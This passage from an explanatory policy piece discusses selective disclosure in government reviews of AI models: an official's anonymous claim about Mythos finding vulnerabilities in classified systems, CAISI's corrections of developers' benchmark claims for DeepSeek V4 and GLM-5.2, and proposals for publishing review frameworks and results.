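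Officials can disclose selectively too. In June one anonymously told a reporter that Anthropic's Mythos had found weaknesses in highly sensitive government computer systems during an exercise with intelligence agencies, according to AP's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The claim came without a published report that would let readers judge how serious the weaknesses were or compare Mythos with other models.

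CAISI has corrected developers' selective claims about two open models. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 was about level with American models that were two months old, but on CAISI's benchmarks it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between Anthropic's Opus 4.7's and Opus 4.8's, but CAISI measured it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test. CAISI could publish both corrections because its results were unclassified. If an American company gave a flattering account of a classified test, the NSA might know that it was misleading but be unable to say so without declassifying part of the finding.

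The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, has asked the White House to publish the framework, which the White House had also withheld from a freedom of information request. Publication would at least tell customers what a review involves. The government could also require any company that announces a review to publish the details a regulator would need in a certificate, along with the result or the words "result withheld". It could publish a list of all reviewed models after their release, so that companies could not mention only the reviews that went well. A company that expected a bad result might then decline the voluntary review, and the only public sign would be its model's absence from the list.
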